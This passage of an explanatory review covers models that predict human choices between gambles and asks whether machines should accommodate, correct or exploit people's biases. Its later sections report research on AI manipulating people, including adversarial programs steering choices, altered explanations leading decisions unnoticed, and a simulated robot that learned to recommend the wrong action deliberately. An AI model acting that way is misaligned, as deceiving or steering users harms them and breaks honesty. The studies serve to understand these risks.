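The gap between the top two entries could be due to chance, but the entry without theory did significantly worse than the winner. All seven entries that combined theory with machine learning used the same theory, or a close variant of it, rather than prospect theory.

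### How BEAST works

Best Estimate and Sampling Tools (BEAST), which Ido Erev and colleagues published in 2017, has no value function and no weighting function. It assumes that a person compares the expected values of two options, imagines a few outcomes of each, and combines the two comparisons. The person chooses option 1 over option 2 if

[EV(1) − EV(2)] + [S(1) − S(2)] + random error > 0

Here S is the average of the outcomes that the person imagines for an option. Each imagined outcome comes from one of four methods. For the choice between an 80% chance of $130 and a certain $100, they work like this:

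| Method | What the person imagines | Effect on this choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Outcomes at their stated odds | The gamble looks $30 better 80% of the time |
| Equal odds | Every outcome is equally likely | The gamble looks $30 better only half the time |
| Pessimistic | The worst outcome of each option | The gamble looks $100 worse |
| Sign only | All gains are the same size | The gamble never looks better, and looks worse 20% of the time |

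The gamble's expected value is $4 higher, but the model predicts a mixture of choices even without random error. Someone who imagines one outcome by the unbiased method gets 4 + 30 = 34 in four cases out of five and gambles. Someone who uses the pessimistic method gets 4 − 100 = −96 and takes the $100.

Imagining only a few outcomes also favours the option that is better most of the time, even if it is occasionally much worse. As people receive feedback, BEAST uses the three distorted methods less often and draws the unbiased outcomes from results they have seen. The same model can therefore handle choices based on stated odds and choices based on experience.

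Plonsky and colleagues compared BEAST with CPT on 48 new problems with stated odds and no feedback. The typical error below is the root mean squared error in the predicted share of people choosing an option, in percentage points.

| Model | Typical error | Equivalent number of observations |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 10 points | 15.2 |
| CPT with random error | 14 points | 7.2 |
| CPT without random error | 37 points | 1.0 |

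By this estimate, a robot that had watched eight people face one of these choices would predict the next person's choice better from how many of them chose each option than from CPT. The table also shows that CPT predicts poorly without random error, because it then has everyone choosing the same option.

BEAST had some advantages in this comparison. Three of its creators helped to organise the competition, and the researchers fitted it to extra data from problems with feedback or unknown odds. *Beyond analytic bounds* describes another comparison, of 58 published models, in which a variant of CPT best predicted individual people's choices, both for gains and for gambles that mixed gains with losses. The main track of CPC18 scored predictions of group averages, so the best model may depend on whether the task is to predict a group's average choices or one person's.

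### What networks learned from choices13k

Theory might have helped in CPC18 only because 210 problems are too few for a learning algorithm. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* with choices13k, a dataset of about 13,000 gamble problems. They analysed 9,831 of these, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. Each person's pay depended on one of their choices, picked at random.

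The researchers kept the structure of each theory but let a neural network find the best curves for it. The simplest version is the noisy-rational model with a learned utility function u:

P(A) ∝ exp(β · Σ pₖ · u(xₖ))

Replacing each probability pₖ with a learned weight w(pₖ) turns this into prospect theory. Other versions removed more of the theory's assumptions, until the network could use any rule that took both gambles into account. Peterson and colleagues tested each version on about 1,000 problems they had not used to fit it.

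| What the model can learn | Problems where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| A utility function | 81.4% |
| A utility function and a weighting function | 82.3% |
| Any rule that uses both gambles | 84.8% |
| Mixtures of two utility and two weighting functions | 84.2% |

The top two rows compare prospect theory with a noisy-rational model with curved utility, a comparison missing from the studies of robots and drivers. Adding probability weighting increased the share of problems where the model correctly predicted the majority's choice by less than one percentage point. The learned weighting curve overweighted low probabilities, but much less than standard estimates do. Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to the wider range of problems in their data. If many of a robot's decisions depend only on which action a person is more likely to take, curved utility may be enough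 for most of them.

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which ranks outcomes before weighting them, predicted better than the version of prospect theory without ranking when the networks had only as much data as earlier experiments provided. With all the data, it did worse. This agrees with Bernheim and Sprenger's evidence that people do not rank outcomes, although the difference was small.

The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. Peterson and colleagues then restricted what each gamble's value could depend on, and found that the amounts in the competing gamble mattered most. They built a simpler model, the mixture of theories, to capture this. It has two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that is loss-averse. It also has two probability weighting functions, one that uses the true probabilities and one that overweights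 small ones. Two networks take both gambles as input and set how much of each function to use. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model skips this calculation and predicts that the worse gamble will be chosen a fixed share of the time.

An invented example shows why this matters. Take a coin flip to win $150 or lose $100, with the exponent α = 0.88. The flip has a value of 12.3 without loss aversion and −23.6 with λ = 2.25. If m is the share of the loss-averse function in the mixture, the flip's value is

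12.3 − 35.9 · m

If the other option changes so that m rises from 20% to 50%, the value of the flip falls from about 5 to about −6, although the flip is the same. The noisy-rational and risk-aware models both give each action a value that does not depend on the alternatives. A robot that fits either model to one pair of actions may therefore mispredict people's choices when one of those actions appears in a different pair.

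Learning such effects takes a lot of data. The learned utility function needed about a quarter of the roughly 9,000 training problems to beat the formulas researchers had proposed, and the learned version of prospect theory needed about a fifth. A robotics team that collects answers to a dozen questions will do better with one of those formulas.

Although choices13k is large, its online participants chose less consistently than people in earlier laboratory experiments. When one gamble was plainly better, the share who chose it was usually 62% to 97% online, compared with 84% to 100% in the laboratory. A network trained on the laboratory data predicted the online choices poorly. Assuming that about 28% of the online participants guessed at random, and adding noise to the others' choices, closed more than half of the gap in accuracy between this network and one trained on choices13k. Some of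 what a network learns from choices13k may therefore be the participants' inattention, and a driver in traffic might be more attentive.

### Giving a theory to a learning algorithm

The winning entry in CPC18, later called BEAST-GB, uses gradient boosting (GB), which builds small decision trees one after another and fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. For each problem, the algorithm receives the amounts and probabilities, 13 features based on BEAST's psychological assumptions, and BEAST's prediction. It learns when to correct that prediction.

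Removing either kind of theoretical information, BEAST's prediction or the 13 features, reduced accuracy. A simpler tree-based algorithm that used a theory's prediction also did better than the theory alone, for every theory tested. The gain was tiny for CPT with random error (from 7.2 equivalent observations to 7.6) and larger for BEAST (from 15.2 to 16.8). With this little data, it still helps to give a learning algorithm a good theory to start with.

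Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, report that BEAST-GB also predicted choices in two large datasets more accurately than both neural networks trained on extensive data and dozens of behavioural models. It predicted behaviour in new experimental settings better than using people's choices in another setting as the prediction. Peterson and colleagues had found that BEAST alone fell behind their best network as the data grew, so a theory can improve a model's predictions even when other models predict better than the theory alone.

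Other approaches combine theory and data differently. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) trains a network first on many artificial choices generated from a theory, then on a much smaller set of human choices to correct the predictions it learned from the theory. Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky, in *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model*, instead rewrite BEAST so that an algorithm can learn its parameters from data. Each part of the model keeps its psychological meaning, but the algorithm has less freedom than in BEAST-GB.

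### Language models trained on human choices

All of these models need amounts and probabilities as numbers. A language model can read a description of the task, so in principle one model can predict behaviour in many different experiments. *Centaur* describes the largest attempt so far at such a model. Its training data, called Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments, including choices13k and CPC18. The researchers wrote out each experiment as text and marked the participants' choices with special brackets. They then added small trainable components to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and trained these to predict only the marked choices.

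In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure, and in some entirely new kinds of task. This breadth is its main advantage over BEAST-GB, which works only for choices between gambles. But Centaur's input includes the participant's earlier choices. The participant's habits or repetition could explain part of its success, so a good score doesn't prove that it has learned how people weigh risks.

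Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, criticise Centaur for predicting behaviour without explaining it. They argue that understanding people takes more than matching what they do. The data are also limited, because most participants came from Western countries and the dataset lacks their ages and social status, according to *Study*, a heise online news report on the project.

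Zhu and colleagues tried to get explanations by training a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, on choices13k. For each problem, the model wrote 12 different lines of reasoning, each ending in a prediction of how many people would choose option B. The reward for each was

1 − |predicted share − actual share|

plus a small bonus for the right format. If 71% of people chose B and the model predicted 60%, this part of the reward was 0.89. Training made the reasoning behind the better predictions more likely. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model to give predictions without reasoning, both in the ordinary way and in the way used for Centaur.

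| Model | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory with learned curves | 0.0204 | 14.3 points |
| Language model, Centaur's method | 0.0155 | 12.4 points |
| Language model that explains its predictions | 0.0148 | 12.2 points |
| Language model, ordinary training | 0.0144 | 12.0 points |
| Mixture of theories | 0.0113 | 10.6 points |

The three language models did about equally well, so asking for an explanation did not detectably reduce accuracy. All three beat prospect theory but not the mixture of theories, although Zhu and colleagues took the figures for these two from the earlier research rather than running both theories on the same test.

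After training, psychological factors and biases appeared more often in the explanations. When the researchers replaced the human choices with those of an expected-value maximiser, the explanations changed to match the new choices. But the reward depends only on the prediction and its format, so an explanation could help the model predict that most people will take a gamble and still be wrong about why they take it.

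### Gambles described in words

Language models may have their clearest advantage when no numbers are stated. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) used 1,000 problems in which both options were described only in words. One description, for example, presented an option's consistency as a strength but included a warning that it could bring no big rewards. About 31 people answered each problem, and their pay depended on the actual gambles described.

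The most accurate model was OpenAI's GPT-4o after further training on these problems and on choices between numerical gambles, with a typical error of 10.5 points. When GPT-4o was trained on the descriptions alone, its error was 11 points, and adding 20,000 artificial choices generated by BEAST did not make it more accurate. In another approach, a language model rated each description on BEAST's psychological features and a standard algorithm predicted choices from those ratings. Its error was almost 20 points.

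The order reversed on numerical gambles from choices13k. BEAST-GB had a typical error of just under 10 points, compared with slightly over 10 for GPT-4o, and both predicted the majority's choice 89% of the time. The difference is small, and it is uncertain because the test had only 104 problems. Still, the two tests together suggest that a theory built for numbers is much less useful when a machine must first guess how people interpret a description.

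### Asking a language model without further training

An engineer's easiest option is to ask a general language model what a person would do. Marantz and Plonsky cite a 2024 paper by Liu, Geng and colleagues, *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, whose title gives its main finding. A planner that relied on the language model's answers would repeat some of the optimal model's mistakes.

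Language models can also make people look too cautious. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, gave GPT-4o and the smaller reasoning model o1-mini the age, gender, education, income and city of 1,307 survey participants, and asked the models to predict how each person had chosen between gambles. The researchers then estimated risk aversion r from the real and predicted choices, using the utility function

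u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

A person with r = 0 maximises expected value, and a higher r means more caution.

| City | Real people | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

These differences are large. One gamble in the Sydney survey offered an even chance of 20 or 0.50. Someone with the real participants' average r would value it at about 7.3, while GPT-4o's predictions imply a value of 1.7. GPT-4o overestimated caution in all four cities, despite instructions to focus on expected values. The smaller model overestimated it in three cities and underestimated it in Hong Kong. Prompts in Chinese made the predictions for Hong Kong and Nanjing less accurate, although most participants there had answered in Chinese. No single correction for excess rationality or excess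 caution would fix all of these errors.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann et al., 2025) tested 45 language models on 20 datasets of human answers, from moral dilemmas to choices13k. A model scores 100 if it predicts the exact share of people who gave each answer, and 0 if it does only as well as assuming that all answers are equally common. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. For comparison, if 80% of people chose one of two options, a model that predicted 62% would score about 40. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero.

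These results come from models released by 2025, so they are a poor guide to current models' performance. Scores rose steadily with model size and were closely related to performance on a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, which suggests that newer models should predict people better. But giving models more time to reason did not help. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions when most people agreed and made them worse when people were divided. This problem matters for a planner if it persists, because a model that overestimates the probability of the majority's choice gives too little weight to drivers who do something else.

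### From gambles to roads and robots

BEAST-GB, the mixture of theories and CPT all need payoffs and odds as inputs, but a car at a junction has no data on the late fee, the ticket or what the driver thinks the odds are. Replacing a theory with a network trained on gambles therefore improves only the easiest part of the prediction. The yellow-light system VISTA-DZ avoids the problem because it doesn't use payoffs or odds, but it was most reliable on real roads when its training data included data from real roads.

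Learning from past behaviour also becomes less reliable when an AI system changes the situation. A self-driving car that starts to edge forward at junctions will meet reactions that are rare in recordings of human drivers. An engineer can still use a theory to predict those reactions from the new payoffs and odds and, if the prediction is wrong, check which assumption failed.

Predicting choices is harder in shared tasks because people also think about what their partner will do. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* analysed over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 simple two-player games. A neural network predicted people's choices better than the leading theories did, and a simpler model based on it showed that how far people reasoned about others depended on the game's complexity. Tian and colleagues' planner assigns each person a fixed level of reasoning, so it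 could misjudge someone who thinks ahead in an empty corridor but not in a crowded one.

Large datasets help less with differences between individuals. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted their mixture of theories to each participant, its mean squared error on that person's other choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory, a much smaller advantage than for group averages. In *Learning to Represent Individual Differences for Choice Decision Making*, Chen, Weng and colleagues (2022) trained a network to describe each of 1,205 people with a list of numbers, based on their choices between gambles. They also tried building the list from what people wrote about their interests. The learned descriptions improved predictions and beat a psychological model with four parameters per person. However, that model had no probability weighting, so the result doesn't show that the network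 would beat CPT. Each person had also answered 64 questions, far more than a robot could ask a new partner.

Shah and colleagues' experiment showed that accurate predictions are also not enough for reward inference. BEAST-GB and Centaur were built to predict choices, and neither separates what a person wants from their biases. An engineer using them to infer what people want would still have to add assumptions about which part of a choice reflects a bias.

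BEAST-GB is easier to inspect than most learned models because its predictions in CPC18 correlated at 0.963 with BEAST's. An engineer can therefore explain most of its predictions by looking at what BEAST assumes people imagine. The explanation fails when the learning algorithm has substantially changed BEAST's prediction, and an engineer would most want to understand the changes large enough to make a car turn instead of wait.

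## Whether a bias is a mistake, and what a machine should do about it

A machine can predict, without knowing why, that most people will take a certain $100 over an 80% chance of $130. But the gamble pays $104 on average, so the machine needs to know the reason if it is going to advise people or choose for them.

Someone who turns down an 80% chance of winning money for a sure amount, even though the gamble pays more on average, may dislike risk, in which case the choice is right for them. They may want the most money on average but treat 80% as if it were lower. They may have decided that the choice wasn't worth much thought, or they may have found the gamble hard to value and settled for a rough estimate. Several of these can be true of the same person.

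### Noise, effort and doubt

Resource rationality is a way of judging decisions that takes into account the effort of thinking about them. If working out the average payoff takes effort worth more than $4, a person who cares only about average dollars does better to take the $100 without doing the calculation. Xavier Gabaix and Thomas Graeber presented a similar theory at the American Economic Association's *Complexity and its Consequences* (2026) session. They treat the mind as an economy that produces decisions, and they count a task as more complex when more of its components matter.

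Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, explain distorted probabilities as a good response to a noisy mind. In their model, the brain records a probability p as a signal:

m = F(p) + noise

The person combines this signal with a prior, their expectation of which probabilities are common, and takes the average of the values that remain plausible as their estimate. As a simplified example, suppose the brain records log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and the prior pulls each estimate 30% of the way towards even odds. A probability of 5% has log-odds of −2.94, which shrink to −2.06, or about 11%. The same rule turns 95% into 89%. These estimates are biased at both ends, but across all the probabilities the person meets, their average squared error is smaller than the raw signal's.

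Tong and colleagues tested the model on 86 people's estimates of the share of coloured dots in a picture, and on how people priced and chose between gambles. The model fitted the data best when it assumed that the brain's precision was highest near 0% and 100%. In a new experiment where the percentages clustered around two values, people's priors shifted to match, but the pattern of their precision stayed the same. If the same happens outside the laboratory, a weighting parameter fitted to people in one environment may be wrong for another. The account is easier to believe for dots than for a driver who reads "5%", because the number is easy to read and the noise would have to come from using it.

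*A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”* (Enke and Graeber, 2026) studies a related idea, cognitive uncertainty, which is a person's doubt about which choice is best for them given their own preferences. The note is a reply to *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), which is about how to tell whether a choice needs correcting. In that paper, a choice is improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and perfect reasoning would choose differently. An improvable choice need not be a mistake. It may be sensible for a person to skip the sum, which a machine can do with very little compute.

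Low confidence in a risky choice may be a warning sign, but it may also reflect uncertainty about the outcome. When Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they were less than fully confident in such a choice, the top reason in half of the cases was that they couldn't know what they would get. Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and found almost the same share. They then asked these people what they had meant, and 74% of the answers were that the uncertain outcome made it hard to know which choice was best. That supports Enke and Graeber's reading of the question, though people gave these answers afterwards and had only two to pick from.

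People's confidence in their choices is a poor guide for a machine trying to identify mistakes. In the experiments by Bernheim and colleagues, people who took the certain amount were more confident than people who gambled, so a machine that treated doubt as a sign of error would push people towards caution. Enke and Graeber agree that cognitive uncertainty is not a general test for mistakes, and suggest that some anomalies reflect imperfect information rather than mistakes or unusual preferences.

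### Complicated options without risk

If difficulty causes the biases, they should also appear in equally difficult choices that involve no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this with sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 held nothing. The lottery version paid the amount in one randomly chosen box. The "mirror" version paid the average across all the boxes, which was $22.50. Because the mirror's payment was certain, risk preferences can't justify valuing it at any other amount.

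The main experiment had 184 online participants, who valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong, even though people who chose in a loss-averse way could not have lost money on the mirrors. People who showed the patterns strongly in one format tended to show them strongly in the other (correlation 0.62), and only 14% showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors. Among university students with five times the stakes, the mirror effects were weaker, at 82% of the lottery effect for the fourfold pattern and 54% for apparent loss aversion.

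Oprea concluded that the patterns are largely mistakes caused by complexity and that policymakers should not treat them as something people want. A machine designed on this basis would be free to override most of the caution that CPT describes.

Critics replied that many participants had not understood the task. Uri Simonsohn made this case on the blog Data Colada, based on an analysis with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu. Three quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among those who got every question right, the median person valued mirrors at exactly what the mirrors paid out and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Some answers also made no sense under any theory. About 21% of participants valued a smaller chance of $25 above a larger one, or did something equivalent, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

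Careless answers can produce the same pattern as prospect theory. Someone who values every option at a random amount between $0 and $25 will give an average of $12.50, which is $10 too high for an option worth a tenth of $25 and $10 too low for one worth nine tenths. Someone who is careless with lotteries is probably careless with mirrors too, which would also produce a correlation between their answers to the two.

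Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to train people, and that errors fell sharply with feedback. The result also depended on using the median. If 55% of people value a mirror at its true $2.50 and 45% value it at $8, the median is $2.50 but the mean is about $5. Among participants who made no errors in training, the mean still showed the full pattern in mirrors, and the correlation with lotteries remained. About three quarters of all departures from the true value were in the direction prospect theory predicts.

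That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems. For the options that test the fourfold pattern, answers spread evenly between $0 and $25 would go in that direction 75% to 90% of the time. Careless answers also distort the mean more than any other statistic.

Bernheim and colleagues then made the absence of risk clearer. In one of their experiments, 1,200 people chose between bags of tickets in a format close to Oprea's. Each option was the better one in half of the riskless choices, so people without a bias would have picked the simply described option 50% of the time. Participants picked it 60% of the time under the basic instructions and 53% when reminded that the task involved no risk. In the risky versions, people given the extra reminders still took the certain amount 76% of the time.

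After the reminder, people still picked the smaller payment in 27% of choices in the riskless task, but their errors no longer leaned much in one direction. So difficulty clearly causes mistakes, but there is little sign that it causes this bias in people who know they face no risk. The experiment covered caution over small stakes and the common ratio effect. It did not cover the valuations in which Oprea found the fourfold pattern, so the dispute over those isn't settled.

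In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) objects to how Oprea framed the question. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences", and they based their theory on general principles of perception. Wakker argues that if riskless options produce the same pattern, complexity helps to explain prospect theory rather than replacing it. In a shorter reply to the blog, Oprea also denied that he wanted to replace prospect theory as a description of behaviour. The remaining dispute is whether the behaviour it describes is what people want.

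### How sure a machine has to be

The explanations call for different responses to the person who takes the $100:

| Why they take it | What the machine learns about their wants | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| They dislike the risk | They are better off with the $100 | Respect the choice |
| They treat 80% as a lower chance | They might prefer the gamble if they judged the odds correctly | Make the odds clearer |
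| Working out the average isn't worth the effort | They might prefer the gamble if somebody did the sum | Do the sum for them |
| The gamble confused them | Very little | Ask a simpler question |

Suppose the machine could swap the $100 for the gamble. A person who wants the most money on average would gain $4. But for a person whose utility is the square root of the money, the gamble is worth only about $83, so they would lose $17. The machine should make the swap only if it is more than about 81% sure that the person wants the most money on average. It can rarely be that sure from behaviour alone, because different combinations of wants and biases can produce the same choices.

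Telling the person that the gamble pays $104 on average requires no such confidence. People who misjudged the gamble can switch to it, and people who dislike the risk can keep the $100. The message isn't perfectly neutral, because some people will take the number as advice, but a person who knows what they want can ignore it.

### Planning around a bias

The least intrusive way to use a human model is to accommodate the choice it predicts, which doesn't require determining whether that choice is a mistake. The robot that predicted people would build the stable tower of cups reached for a different cup and left the decision to them. Similarly, a self-driving car waits when it predicts that another driver will accelerate.

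Accommodating a person's biases becomes harder to defend when the machine acts on that person's behalf. An assistant that learns to repeat its user's choices will also repeat the user's errors, and it will make them more often than the user could.

### Correcting a bias

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that helps someone who is still learning what they like. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown average rewards. In the paper's version, the person asks for an option, the robot decides which one to use, and only the person sees the reward. People who did better alone were not always easier to help, because the robot depends on how much it can learn from their choices.

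In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) give the person a CPT bias and let the robot see which of three kinds of reward appears, but not what each is worth. The robot looks for values that, once distorted by CPT, explain the person's past choices. It then reverses the distortion and picks the option with the highest undistorted value.

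Each of the 300 simulations consisted of 300 choices between two options. The unbiased agent in the table explores by adding a bonus to options it has tried less often.

| Task | Unbiased agent | Biased person alone | Biased person with robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky option better on average | 100.4 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| Safe option better on average | 155.9 | 161.4 | 159.2 |

In the task where taking risks brought higher returns, the robot recovered only about 12% of the return lost to the bias, and the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). In the task where caution brought higher returns, the biased person did better alone than with the robot's help. The robot also knew the person's exact bias parameters, which no robot would know about a real person. Koller and colleagues consider it a good sign that the team moved closer to the unbiased agent in both tasks, but in the task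 that favored caution, this meant a lower return for the person.

A machine can also leave the choice with the person and change how it presents the options. Optimal nudging, a framework by Frederick Callaway, Mathew Hardy and Thomas Griffiths, assumes that a person decides which information is worth the effort of examining. The machine predicts what the person will look at under each possible presentation, then picks the presentation that leads to the best result after subtracting that effort. For the gamble, it might show the average payoff if the person would not otherwise work it out. The machine still needs an estimate of what counts as a good result for that person, and errors in that estimate make the nudge worse.

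*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) tested a correction on real people, although for biases unrelated to risk. Participants taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as red cards in the first, blue cards in the second and green cards in either. Teachers may keep sorting red and blue cards because these resemble the rule, and never rule out that shape matters instead. They may also interpret the learner's answers to fit their expectations and stop teaching too early.

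The learner tracked both what it knew and what the teacher probably thought it knew, an ability called second-order theory of mind. It compared the teacher's actions with those of several simulated teachers, some of them biased. When it detected a gap between its knowledge and the teacher's impression of that knowledge, it added a sentence such as "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape", followed by a possibility it had not yet ruled out.

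The analysis covered 30 people, who each taught this learner and two simpler ones. The simpler learners could also make two statements at a time, so any advantage would not come just from saying more. Callaghan and colleagues report that people's card choices became significantly more informative with the second-order learner, and they seemed to find its feedback more useful.

The study doesn't establish that the teachers were biased in the way the learner assumed, because learning what a student is still unsure about would help an unbiased teacher too. In one simulation, the learner mistakenly gave its corrective feedback to a teacher with no bias. This did little harm, because the feedback only told the teacher something true about the learner.

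### Exploiting a bias

Predictable choices can also be manipulated, as Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan showed in 2020. They trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a task. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to influence that network, and tested it on real people. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, described the research as a reason for organisations to learn the risks of such technology.

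In one task, people chose repeatedly between two options, and the adversary decided when each would give a reward. It had to assign the same number of rewards to both, yet it steered people to the option it had targeted about 70% of the time. In another, people pressed a button for one symbol and held back for a different one. The adversary raised the number of errors by almost 25% by rearranging the order of the symbols. In the third task, people invested money with the adversary, which decided how much to return. One version aimed to earn as much as possible and another aimed for a fair split, and both succeeded. The adversary controlled almost everything a person saw in these simple games, so the results are weak evidence of how far a machine could steer someone in ordinary life.

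In more recent experiments, people made decisions with advice from an AI system, a setting closer to everyday work. Researchers modelled how people combine the system's recommendations with its explanations, then altered the explanations to lead people towards particular decisions. This worked whether the aim was harmful or benign, and people often noticed nothing unusual.

Theory suggests that some departures from expected utility make a person easier to persuade. Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink (2022), in *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents*, give an example that works like this. A car is equally likely to have fault A, fault B, fault C or no fault. Its owner will pay for a repair only if they are at least two-thirds sure which fault it has. The mechanic, who knows the answer, names the true fault if there is one and names a fault at random if there is none. The owner knows that the mechanic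 does this. After hearing "fault A", they work out that its probability is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 75%

The owner therefore pays every time, including when nothing is wrong, although they would have refused without the message.

Someone who maximises expected utility could not be persuaded this way. The value they place on the repair after each message must average out to its value before any message, so if they would have refused at first, at least one message must leave them refusing. The owner can be persuaded because their rule depends on being fairly sure of a single fault. CPT belongs to the same broad class of rules, though people who follow it may not all be so easy to persuade.

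### One model and several objectives

All these machines solve the same kind of problem. If P(a | m) is the human model's prediction that the person takes action a after the machine does m, the machine picks the m that maximises

Σ P(a | m) · J(a, m)

where J is the machine's objective. The human model can stay exactly the same while J changes.

For a person with the median CPT parameters from 1992, a 5% chance of losing $500 feels as bad as a certain loss of about $41, although the average loss is $25. An insurer's planner can use the $41 figure to forecast how many people will buy a policy at $30. An adviser can use it to find customers who may be overestimating the risk and show them the average loss, and a seller can use it to charge $40.

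A machine can accommodate or exploit a bias if it predicts people's choices accurately, which it can learn to do from past choices without any theory. Correcting a bias also requires an estimate of what the person wants. A developer with plenty of data can therefore build a machine that exploits people's biases before knowing enough to build one that corrects them.

An AI system can learn to manipulate people even when its objective isn't hostile. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that searches buildings for threats and tells its human partner whether to put on protective gear. The robot's only goal was to finish quickly and keep the partner safe. When Guo and colleagues modeled the partner as someone who does the opposite of what a distrusted robot recommends, the robot learned to deliberately recommend the wrong action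 while trust was low. It stopped after they added a reward for gaining trust, which barely reduced mission performance. The original objective was in the partner's interest but didn't reward honest advice, so the robot gave honest advice only when it served that objective.

### Correcting people who have not asked

One argument for correction is that a machine can't avoid influencing people, because it has to describe options in some words and some order. The disease problem showed how much wording can matter. If every presentation favours one option, the machine may as well use a presentation that helps the person. Some errors are also beyond dispute, such as choosing the worse pair of gambles in the 1981 problem when nobody had added up the totals, and few people would object to a machine adding them up.

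The case against overruling a person's choice is strongest when it is less clear that the choice is an error. Bernheim and colleagues argue that doing so requires a high standard of proof, because wrongly calling a sound choice an error does more damage than missing a real error. They also doubt that anyone can prove a person's aims wrong. A researcher can show that someone who buys sugary drinks doesn't know the health risks. But if the buyer knows the risks and still thinks the drinks are worth it, no fact would show that they are wrong.

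Checking whether people understand their options is a fairer way to identify mistakes than assuming a bias, and people who pass this check still tend to be cautious. Bernheim and colleagues had people write down the chance and payoff of each result just before choosing. Those who got this right took the certain amount over a gamble 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who got it wrong. The test is incomplete, since in riskless tasks it missed a substantial share of objectively wrong choices. Still, a machine that attributed this caution to misunderstood odds would usually be wrong.

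Silent correction is the hardest kind to justify, because people who don't know that a machine has changed their choice can't object or judge whether the change was for their benefit or its owner's. An explanation that they are free to ignore gives them the chance to do both. The evidence so far suggests that explanations are also safer than silent correction when the machine has misjudged the bias.

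Asking people in advance whether they want help solves part of the problem. Someone who knows that they tend to take $100 today could tell a machine to hold out for $110 tomorrow, and the machine would then be following a standard the person had set. But if they ask for the $100 when the day arrives, the machine has two conflicting instructions from the same person. Even if a model of the person predicted the change of mind precisely, that prediction wouldn't determine which instruction the machine should follow.
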